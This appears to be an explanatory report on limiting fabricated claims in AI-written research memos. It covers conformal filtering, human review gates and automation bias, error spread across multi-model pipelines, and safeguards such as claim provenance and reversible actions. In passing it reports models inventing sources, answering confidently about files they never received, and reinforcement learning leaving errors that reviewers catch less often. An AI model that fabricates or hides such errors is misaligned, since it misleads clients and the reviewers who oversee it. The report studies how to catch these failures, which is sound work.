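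Some of a probe's success may come from surface features of the text rather than information the model has learned. A probe that Wang trained on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random parameters still scored 62.5% by picking up those features. Training a probe on one set of financial questions and testing it on another lowered the score by 7–16 percentage points, so the firm would probably need to label answers and train a new probe for each kind of work.

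Most of the confident errors also differed from fabricated claims, because the models had the filing in front of them and either miscalculated or used the wrong figure. The memo firm could catch many such mistakes by recalculating or checking the source. Wang didn't test whether probes can detect an invented survey, though Guo and Li's theory about limited memory suggests that confident errors will also occur when models answer from recall.

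### Conformal filtering

A firm that picks a confidence threshold by judgement has no assurance about how many errors will pass it. Conformal filtering instead sets the threshold from labelled examples, in a way that guarantees a limit on the share of responses that still contain a false claim. It has seven steps:

1. Collect prompts like those the system will receive, and have the model answer them.
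2. Split each response into separate claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France and was founded in the 3rd century BC, which contains two.
3. Score every claim with one of the uncertainty signals or a source check, so that a higher score means the claim is more likely to be true.
4. Label every claim true or false.
5. For each response, find the lowest threshold at which all the claims that score above it are true.
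6. Rank these thresholds and choose one that is high enough for the required share of responses.
7. In each new response, delete the claims that don't score above the chosen threshold, and join the rest into a text.

Suppose a labelled memo has five claims. The true ones score 0.95, 0.88 and 0.64, and the false ones score 0.71 and 0.30. The memo's threshold is 0.71, because any lower threshold would let through the false claim that scored 0.71. Keeping only the claims above the threshold retains two true claims and withholds the third.

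If n is the number of labelled responses and α is the acceptable failure rate, the firm should choose the kth smallest threshold, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 labelled memos and an α of 10%, k is 90. A new memo also has a threshold that would make it safe, though the firm doesn't know what it is. If the new memo comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the one the firm chose, ignoring ties. Chen and colleagues state the resulting guarantee as

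Probability that every claim kept in a new response is true ≥ 1 − α

The memo firm starts with about 332 affected memos a month. With an α of 10%, it could expect no more than about 100 a month. An α of 1% would require at least 99 labelled memos, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the method deletes every claim. Labelling the 1,980 claims in 99 memos would cost $9,900 at $5 per claim.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. If the firm's reviewers miss 30% of the fabrications in the labelled memos, "true" in the formula means only that these reviewers accepted the claim. The firm would need to check the labelled memos more thoroughly than ordinary ones.

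### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all prompts. If 5% of the firm's 900 memos on familiar subjects and 55% of its 100 memos on obscure subjects contained a false claim, the average would be 10%. The firm would have met its target, but clients who ordered the obscure memos would be badly served.

Rubashevskii and colleagues found a milder version of this when they set a single threshold for answers about both inventions and landmarks. The answers met the target overall, but the threshold was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. They reduced the difference by training a small model to adjust the threshold to each prompt, although this required several hundred responses per category.

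Ye, Pan and Li (2026) point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that an exact guarantee for each individual prompt is impossible without further assumptions. They offer a weaker guarantee that accounts for features of the prompt, such as its difficulty, but it ensures only that a set of candidate answers contains at least one correct answer. That could help an analyst who can choose between the candidates, but not a client who needs a finished memo.

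The guarantee also requires new responses to resemble the labelled ones. When Chen and colleagues set thresholds for one model using claims written by another, GPT-4, the share of responses free of false claims could fall below the target, especially for mathematics and when the target was high. In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new responses with plausible false ones, and the share fell further as they replaced more. Adding enough false claims to the labelled data restored the guarantee but left many more responses empty. A firm that labelled memos from a month with few fabrications could therefore miss its target when the fabrication rate rose.

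Even a change of settings can break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions, where conformal prediction returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They kept the models and questions the same and varied only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, and the numerical precision of the model's parameters, which developers often reduce to save memory.

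| Settings when choosing the threshold | Sets containing the right option |
|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different, on average | 63.9% |
| Different, worst case | 50.8% |

These figures are for one benchmark and one combination of settings in use. In other cases the effect was sometimes small, or it made the sets larger than necessary. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calculate a threshold for every combination of settings and use the most cautious threshold. A firm that runs its own model can do this, but a firm that rents one may not know when the supplier changes the settings.

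*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for unfamiliar inputs in software that translates instructions into formal logic. Before translation, a filter compares each instruction with earlier ones and sets aside the unusual ones. The guarantee then depends on the filter catching instructions that differ greatly from earlier ones, rather than on no such instructions arriving.

The third limitation is that the filter may delete most of the response. The guarantee holds for any score, even a random one, because the filter can always meet its target by deleting more claims. If the memo firm scored its claims at random, it would have to delete about 15 of the 20 claims in each memo to reduce the share of affected memos to 10%. To reach 1%, it would have to delete so many that 60% of memos would be empty. A better score keeps more sound claims but doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

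Chen and colleagues found that real scores also kept few true claims at high targets. An empty response counts as a success because it contains nothing false, so they recommend also reporting how often any claims remain and whether those claims are enough to answer the question. In their tests, small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as larger models that stated their confidence, even though the larger models were given the same text. If the memo firm has sources, it should probably score claims against them rather than rely on a language model's stated confidence.

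The surviving claims may also make little sense together. If a filter deletes the sentence that introduces a survey, "its results" in a later sentence has nothing to refer to. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that using a language model to repair such gaps can introduce new fabrications. The firm would then need to check the repaired text, because the guarantee covers only the claims that passed the filter.

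### A risk budget for each question

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposes setting a limit for each question instead of an average over many. The user specifies a risk budget ε, the largest acceptable probability that an answer to this question is invalid. The system then generates answers to the question one at a time, and an automatic verifier marks each as valid or invalid. After n answers, the system calculates the share that are invalid and a margin of error:

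margin = √(ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n))

Mohandas sets δ, the acceptable probability that the system reaches a wrong conclusion about the risk, at 5%. If the invalid share plus the margin is no more than ε, the system accepts the question and returns the next answer it generates. If the share minus the margin is above ε, it rejects the question. If it reaches its maximum number of answers without a decision, it abstains. The margin accounts for repeated checks, so the system can check the result after every answer and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

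| | Conformal filtering | Chance-constrained inference |
|---|---|---|
| Limit applies to | Average over many prompts | Repeated answers to one prompt |
| Needs in advance | Labelled responses | An automatic verifier |
| Work for each prompt | One response and its scores | Many responses, each verified |
| When in doubt | Deletes claims | Returns nothing |

The method doesn't need labelled data that resembles the new question, but it depends heavily on the verifier. If the verifier accepts an invented survey every time, the system will certify the question as safe. A firm with a verifier it can trust could instead check only the answer it intends to release.

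Mohandas tested the method with a risk budget of 40%, far too high for a research memo, and reported that it accepted every easy question and rejected every hard one. But the reported sample sizes don't fit the formula. At that budget, the system needs at least 17 answers to accept a question, even if every answer is valid, but the reported average for easy questions is 9.3. It needs at least 7 to reject a question, but the average for hard questions is 6.1. The results are weak evidence that the method works as described.

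Small risk budgets are also expensive. Even if no answers are invalid, the formula requires about 300 answers to certify a risk of 10% and about 32,000 to certify 1%. If generating and verifying an answer cost one cent, certifying a claim at 1% would cost the memo firm about $320, or 64 times as much as a human review. Certifying it at 10% would cost only $3, but would allow a higher error rate than the 2% the firm's claims already have.

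## Human review gates and what reviewers miss

The memo firm's source check flags 1,300 claims a month, of which 320 are fabricated and 980 are sound. To tell them apart, the firm can use a review gate, holding each memo until a person has approved every flagged claim in it. How many fabrications the gate stops depends on what reviewers see, how much time they have, and how prone they are to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

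### What happens at the gate

Suppose the check flags the sentence in the heat-pump memo that cites a survey of 1,200 installers. The reviewer sees the sentence, the passage it cites and the reason for the flag. To approve the claim, the reviewer must open the source and mark the words that support it. An "approve" button alone would not be enough, because a reviewer could press it without reading anything.

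If the reviewer can't find the survey, they reject the claim and return the memo to the analyst responsible, who deletes the sentence or finds a real source. The new version goes through the same checks, since the replacement could be fabricated too. The reviewer needs enough time and the authority to hold the memo even if a client is waiting. If reviewers earn $60 an hour, the $5 review in the earlier examples buys five minutes, and 1,300 reviews take about 108 hours a month.

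An audit, by contrast, checks memos that clients already have. It can't protect a client who has acted on a false claim, but it doesn't delay any memos, and the firm can check a small sample very thoroughly. The firm could use a gate for the 1,300 flagged claims and an audit for the 18,700 that the software passed.

If reviewers catch 70% of the 320 fabricated claims they see, they miss 96. The software never flagged another 80, so 176 remain, or 0.88% of all claims. If errors are independent, about 16% of memos would contain at least one fabrication. The table shows how these figures change with the reviewers' detection rate.

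| Detection rate at the gate | Fabricated claims released | Share of claims | Share of memos affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 2.00% | 33% |
| 35% | 288 | 1.44% | 25% |
| 70% | 176 | 0.88% | 16% |
| 90% | 112 | 0.56% | 11% |
| 100% | 80 | 0.40% | 8% |

Even perfect reviewers would leave fabrications in 8% of memos, because they never see the other 80 claims.

### Reviewers of output that is usually right

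The 70% figure is an assumption, and experiments suggest it may be optimistic. In two studies reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a language model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial answer, questioned the model freely and then gave a final answer. The model's answer, recorded beforehand, was right for three of each person's four questions.

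Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's recorded answers would have scored 75%. When the recorded answer was wrong, participants were right in 72 of 192 cases (38%), worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Participants worked out the answer or caught the model contradicting itself in only 40 of the 72.

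The second study gave reviewers better conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and the freelancers 73–74%. When GPT-4 was wrong, the freelancers became more confident in its answer after researching it. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding evidence for any part of an explanation made people trust its conclusion. Ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers scored 73% on average, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

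Professionals make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

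*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The published counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, the physicians had the right answer 48 times before they saw the model's answer and 31 times afterwards.

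The table compares these results, with asterisks for derived values.

| Reviewers | Suggestions that were wrong | Reviewers right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 25% | 38%* |
| Physicians in dermatology | 12.5%* | 34%* |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 24%* | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 24%* | 46% |

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others.

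If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the physicians were right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of them hadn't read the advice.

A trial of lung pathologists seems more reassuring, but its error rates appear to be shares of all observations, including those where the AI's advice was right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% pathologists did worse because they adopted a wrong suggestion. The memo firm's reviewers also fail on only about 0.5% of all the month's claims, although they miss 30% of the fabrications in the claims they review.

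The memo firm's reviewers have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They know that software has flagged the claim, and they usually have to compare it with a passage rather than answer a hard question. A detection rate of 70% is therefore possible, but the firm shouldn't rely on it without testing it.

### Why rare errors slip through

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. One reason is that a warning sign, like a software flag, is weaker evidence when fabrications are rare. For example, if 60% of fabricated claims and 6% of sound ones strike a reviewer as odd, most of the odd-seeming claims will be sound whenever fewer than one in 11 claims is fabricated.

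| Claims under review | Share fabricated | Share of odd-looking claims that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 25% | 77% |
| All claims | 2% | 17% |
| Passed by the software | 0.4% | 4% |

A reviewer who investigates only claims that are more likely false than true would check an odd-looking claim in the flagged group but not in the other two. This is reasonable given the odds, but the reviewer catches fewer fabrications where they are rare.

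Habit makes reviewers more likely to miss fabrications. At five minutes a claim, someone reviewing flagged claims finds a fabrication about every 20 minutes if they miss none, while someone reviewing claims that passed would encounter one about every 20 hours. After long runs of sound claims, reviewers come to see checking as a waste of time, and nobody tells them about the fabrications they miss.

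The automatic check therefore reduces reviewers' workload and also concentrates the errors. This second benefit shrinks as the writing model improves. If only 0.1% of claims were fabricated, a reviewer working through the flags would encounter a fabricated claim about every five hours.

### Errors that better training leaves behind

A better model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to see. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that answer questions about images. They trained the models with two versions of reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The ordinary version rewarded only correct answers, while their own also penalised wrong ones, more heavily on questions that people had found hard to judge.

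They then collected 100 sentences containing errors from each version of one model. Ten people judged whether each sentence matched its image, without knowing which version had written it.

| Version | Accuracy on test questions | Errors people caught | Average time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
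| With the extra penalty | 79.0% | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to have made this model's errors harder to spot, probably because it removed a larger share of the obvious ones. The model's error rate fell by 58% on questions about obvious errors but by only 36% on questions about elusive ones, such as whether a boat in a photograph is wooden.

People might still miss fewer errors in total. If the detection rates in the table applied to the test questions, about 12 in every 100 answers would be wrong and go unnoticed before training, 9 after ordinary training and 5 with the extra penalty. The experiment used one model and ten raters, and Pang and colleagues give no margins of error for the detection rates. The result is a reason for the memo firm to retest its reviewers whenever it changes models, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning has the same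 effect on written research.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. Engineers there submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before it is merged. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

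The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. If the memo firm's output and staff grew at the same rates and it still reviewed every flagged claim, the review time per claim would fall from 5 minutes to about 2.4.

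The company's engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. They warn that this measure misses many defects. It would be even less useful for memos, because faulty software may crash, whereas someone has to look for a survey cited in a memo to discover that it was invented.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with signs of AI use than of those without, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. A survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) didn't support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling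 more code, though its correlations can't establish cause.

Naito expresses the limit on review as

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time each needs and C is the reviewers' total time. If the workload grows by a constant percentage g each year and C stays the same, reviewers run out of time after

ln(C / VL) / ln(1 + g) years

The memo firm needs 108 hours of review a month. If it has 130 hours available and its workload grows by 30% a year, it will run out of review hours in about eight months. Doubling the reviewers' hours would delay this by only 2.6 years.

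Naito's argument is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit. The memo firm decides how many memos it issues, so it can stay within the limit by issuing fewer.

### Remedies and their evidence

Putting evidence beside each claim helps on average, but it can also make a wrong claim more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted the model's right answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When they started with the right answer and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the model's answer, compared with 23 of 25 cases otherwise.

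These numbers are small, and the physicians decided which sources were supportive, so the difference may not be due entirely to the sources. It still suggests that the firm should ask reviewers a narrow question, such as whether the passage mentions the 1,200 installers, rather than whether the source seems to support the memo, which invites them to approve anything on the right subject.

AI explanations are a poor substitute for evidence when reviewers check outputs. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Recchia and colleagues gave half of their freelancers a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answers, but these freelancers did no better than the others.

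A reviewer could also form a judgement before seeing the model's answer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment did this, yet of the 48 correct answers they gave when the model was wrong, they abandoned 17. The experiment had no group that saw the model's answer first, so answering first may still have helped somewhat. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial supports giving physicians the AI, but it doesn't establish which order better protects them from its errors.

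A reviewer checking a memo could look up a growth rate in the cited report before seeing the memo's figure. This should expose a misreading, but the reviewer can't do it for an invented survey because there is no report to look up.

Some evidence supports showing reviewers the case against a claim. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. These participants did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. The comparison was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

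A warning can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average rating from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

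The trial tested both warnings together, so either could account for the gain. A green light could also make a reviewer less careful about a fabrication that the rating models miss.

Planted errors are fabrications that the firm adds to the review queue on purpose. If it plants 50 and reviewers catch 35, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. With 200 planted errors at the same detection rate, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real fabrications, or the estimate will be too high. Software must remove every planted error before the memo goes out.

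Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, though none of these experiments tested that. They would make little difference among the flagged claims, because a quarter of those are already fabricated. In an audit of 500 claims that passed the software, reviewers would normally see about two fabrications, or 0.4%. Adding 50 planted ones would raise the share to about 9%.

Most of the evidence for workload limits is observational. Besides the company He and colleagues studied, Naito cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The memo firm could require at least five minutes of review per claim and hold memos back when the queue is full, so that clients wait longer in a busy month but the checks stay as thorough.

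### Whether a gate is worth having

Critics of human review argue that it gives people a task they do badly. Naito draws on a long line of research holding that automation leaves people to watch a system that usually works and step in when it fails in unfamiliar ways. Reviewers may also take the blame for errors they had no real chance of catching. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer without expertise could add cost without doing better than the model.

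The case for gates is strongest when reviewers have evidence that doesn't come from the model. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study could consult only the model they were judging, whereas the memo firm's reviewers can open the source. Reviewers with good evidence can still judge badly, as the freelancers with internet access did, but checking one figure against one passage is much easier than researching contract law from scratch.

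An unreliable gate can also be worthwhile. With a 70% detection rate, the firm's gate cuts the share of affected memos from 33% to 16% for $6,500 a month. But the critics are right that the firm can't treat approval as proof that a memo is sound. If reviewers have no source to check a claim against, or no time to read the source, the firm would be better off leaving the claim out.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

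The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Naito summarises Article 14 as requiring that people be able to monitor these systems and detect and address anomalies. Article 14 also requires developers to design the systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the systems.

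A 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The memo firm's market research would probably not count as high-risk, but a bank that used the same model to assess loan applicants would have to comply with Article 14. The article doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so the bank would still need planted errors, or a similar test, to find out how many mistakes its overseers catch.

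## Stopping a fabricated claim from spreading through later steps

The memo firm's review gate stands between a finished memo and the client, but a claim may go through several steps before it gets there, because many workflows pass one model's output to another. Suppose the model collecting figures for the heat-pump memo invents a survey in which 480 of 1,200 installers plan to hire staff, and adds that it couldn't confirm the source. A second model does the calculations and turns the numbers into 40%. A third drafts the text and writes that the industry is expanding, and a fourth edits the draft and cuts the caveat to save space. The firm then stores the memo in its archive, where a model working on another memo finds it and cites it as a source.

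In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested how easily software can catch an error at each stage of such a process. They had four models in turn extract figures from company filings, analyse them, write a report and review it. After the first step they inserted 346 wrong numbers, most of them 15–40% too high or too low. To find the errors, they used GPT-4o, which searched for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a simple program, which compared each number with the correct one.

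| Output checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analysis | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Written report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came when models turned figures into calculations and then into prose. Some of the decline may only reflect wrong numbers that later models left out, since the percentages use all 346 as the denominator at every stage.

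### Ten steps at 2%

Suppose the firm runs a ten-step process in which each step independently introduces a fabrication 2% of the time, and nothing catches the fabrications. About 18% of runs will contain at least one fabrication (1 − 0.98^10, the earlier formula for memos with steps in place of claims).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a process can have before its success rate falls to a chosen level:

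Number of steps = ln(success rate) / ln(accuracy per step)

At 98% accuracy per step, half of all runs contain an error after about 34 steps. At 99% it takes 69 steps, and at 99.9% it takes 693. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make a much longer process feasible.

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate and that no step corrects an earlier one. Real processes violate both assumptions, and the two violations affect the formula's result in opposite directions.

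### When later steps build on an error

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. But without step-by-step reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors a model had in its history, the less accurate it was at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had, so the old errors were causing new ones. Larger models had the same weakness. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the history also helped, but asking a model to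 check its own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Errors also accumulate in office work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields and then reverse each edit, which should have restored the original. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merge it again. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, by deleting content and by inventing or altering details.

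Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, scored 96.8% for similarity to the original after two edits and 80.9% after 20. It would have ended at about 72% if every pair of edits had done the same proportional damage, so the later edits did less damage on average than the first two. However, a short test is a poor way to predict the results of a long process. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits but ended at 48% and 64%, respectively.

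### When later steps correct one

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that revision by other models can reduce fabrication. They had two or three models answer questions in turn on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported content. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. When they tracked claims from one model to the next, 35% of the changes were corrections and 7% made an error worse. Another 21% of claims kept their error. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the models deleted or spoiled some correct claims.

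Revision seems to help, but probably by less than the main result suggests. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these chains and Llama-3-70B always went last, so some of the improvement may come from differences between the models. In a separate test with GPT-5.3 last, the final score was about 0.33, compared with 0.42 when it wrote the first answer.

Each model in this experiment received the original question and all the earlier answers, on subjects well covered in any large model's training. A later model can use that training to correct the date of a Roman battle, but the training gives it no information about a survey that doesn't exist, so it can at most detect that the source is missing.

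### One check at the end or several along the way

The cost of checking intermediate outputs depends on how many of them are wrong. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-LiteMAS*, describe a workflow in which JEV, the cheap judging service, screens each output and either passes it or escalates it to a more expensive model. With π for the share of outputs that contain an error, r for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

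- Share escalated = πr + (1 − π)f
- Share that slips through = π(1 − r)
- Average cost per output = cost of screening + share escalated × cost of review

With the memo firm's 2% error share, 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, the first two are 6.5% and 0.4%, as in the earlier example.

Wang and colleagues measured the catch rate r and the false-alarm rate f by inserting errors into one step of a run. JEV caught 95.3% of the errors in maths problems and wrongly flagged 4.0% of correct outputs. In programming tasks, it caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 6.7%. If 2% of outputs contained errors, JEV would escalate 5.8% of outputs in maths and 8.4% in programming, and the errors it missed would make up 0.09% and 0.17% of all outputs. Without screening, an inserted error cut accuracy on the maths problems from 97% to 39%, which shows that later steps rarely repaired it. Screening and review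 brought accuracy back to 94%. Real fabrications may be harder to spot than inserted errors, and Wang and colleagues warn that the error share π has to be estimated from ordinary runs.

The next table applies the formulas to 1,000 runs of the ten-step process. It assumes screening costs 10 cents, a $5 review removes every fabrication in the material it covers, and each check covers only what is new since the last one.

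| Where the firm checks | Detection rate | Outputs escalated | Cost | Runs with a fabrication left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 0 | $0 | 183 |
| After every step | 80% | 650 | $4,250 | 39 |
| At the end only | 80% | 187 | $1,036 | 37 |
| At the end only | 50% | 132 | $762 | 91 |

If fabrications are as easy to catch at the end as at the start, a single final check works as well as checking every step, at a quarter of the price. If the final check catches only half of them, checking every step prevents another 52 bad runs at about $67 each. The table leaves out the work the firm must redo when it finds an early error late, and any harm done before the run finishes.

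Singh and Pawar report a far bigger advantage for frequent checks. Without checks, 61% of their wrong numbers reached the final report. A check at the end reduced this only to 58%, while checks at all three handovers reduced it to 16%. But their final check could only record errors, not correct them, so the 58% is in effect a second measurement of an unchecked process. In practice, a firm would hold back or repair a report that failed the check. The checks also compared each number with the correct value, which a firm rarely has.

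The catch rates at each handover are better evidence. Singh and Pawar report 75%, 52% and 11%, but these rates are based on all 346 errors, including those that earlier checks had removed. Of the errors still present, the three checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43%. They caught a similar share while the errors were still figures and calculations, but a smaller share once a model had written the errors into prose.

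The firm should therefore check figures before a model writes about them, and check again before any action that is hard to undo. It doesn't need a check after each of the ten steps. Singh and Pawar also recommend a check before a system stores anything in a memory that other processes read, because one bad entry can reach all of those processes.

A check should also pass the right value to the next model. In 87 of the 266 cases where the checks caught a wrong number, the next model removed it without using the correction, leaving a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar suggest giving the next model the correct figure directly instead of a note about the error.

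### Keeping each claim tied to its source

When one step passes only finished prose to the next, any doubts about the claims in it are lost. The firm could instead have software carry a record for each claim unchanged through every step.

| Field | Claim 17 | Claim 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 480 of 1,200 installers plan to hire | 40% of installers plan to hire |
| Source | None found | Calculated from claim 17 |
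| Supporting passage | None | None |
| Status | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

A calculated claim takes the status of its weakest input, so correct arithmetic can't make an invented survey look confirmed. If someone discovers that claim 17 is false, software can find every claim and memo that depends on it. The archive also needs a rule that a memo never counts as a source. A model that finds the 40% figure in a memo then has to trace it back to the original survey, which in this case doesn't exist.

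Singh and Pawar expect that structured records could prevent some of the loss they measured, but they didn't test any. Models often cite pages that don't support their claims, so the firm still has to check that the cited passage supports the claim when it creates the record.

### Drafts, actions and exact answers

A fabricated claim in a draft does little harm until someone acts on it. The model that drafts a memo therefore shouldn't be able to send it, and a model that proposes paying an invoice, deleting a file or publishing a page shouldn't be able to do so itself. A separate program can hold those permissions and act only on the exact version that passed the checks. If a model changes even one word afterwards, the new version must pass the checks again.

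Making actions reversible reduces the harm an error can do. If a wrong payment costs $1,000 and a one-day delay lets the firm cancel nine out of ten wrong payments, the expected loss per wrong payment falls to $100. With a $5 review that misses 30% of errors, the firm should then review a payment only if its risk of error is above about 7%, up from 0.7% without the delay. The delay helps only if a person or software looks for errors during that day. Similarly, a system can keep deleted files in a recycle bin for a month and save the old version of a page when someone changes it. An email to a client can't be undone once it is sent, so it needs a stricter check beforehand.

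Where a step has an exact answer, ordinary code should do it. A program that adds a column of figures gets the same total every time, and earlier mistakes in the workflow don't make it more error-prone. Giving the model a calculator or letting it run code is a weaker measure, because the model may not use it. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and their scores after 20 edits fell by 6 points on average. The models mostly rewrote whole files. This is a reason to build the code into the workflow so that it always runs. The result doesn't count against using code for sums and sorting, because a short program couldn't have done the tested tasks alone.

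### Stopping when an input is missing

Some fabrications begin when a file doesn't reach the model. If an industry report fails to upload, a model asked to summarise it can still write something plausible from the title alone. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that names Anthropic's Claude as its writer, lists other causes, such as scanned pages with no readable text, files cut off at a length limit and links behind a login.

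The essay reports a result from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The essay's title is about documents, but the test covered only images, so it doesn't establish how often a model invents the contents of a missing text file.

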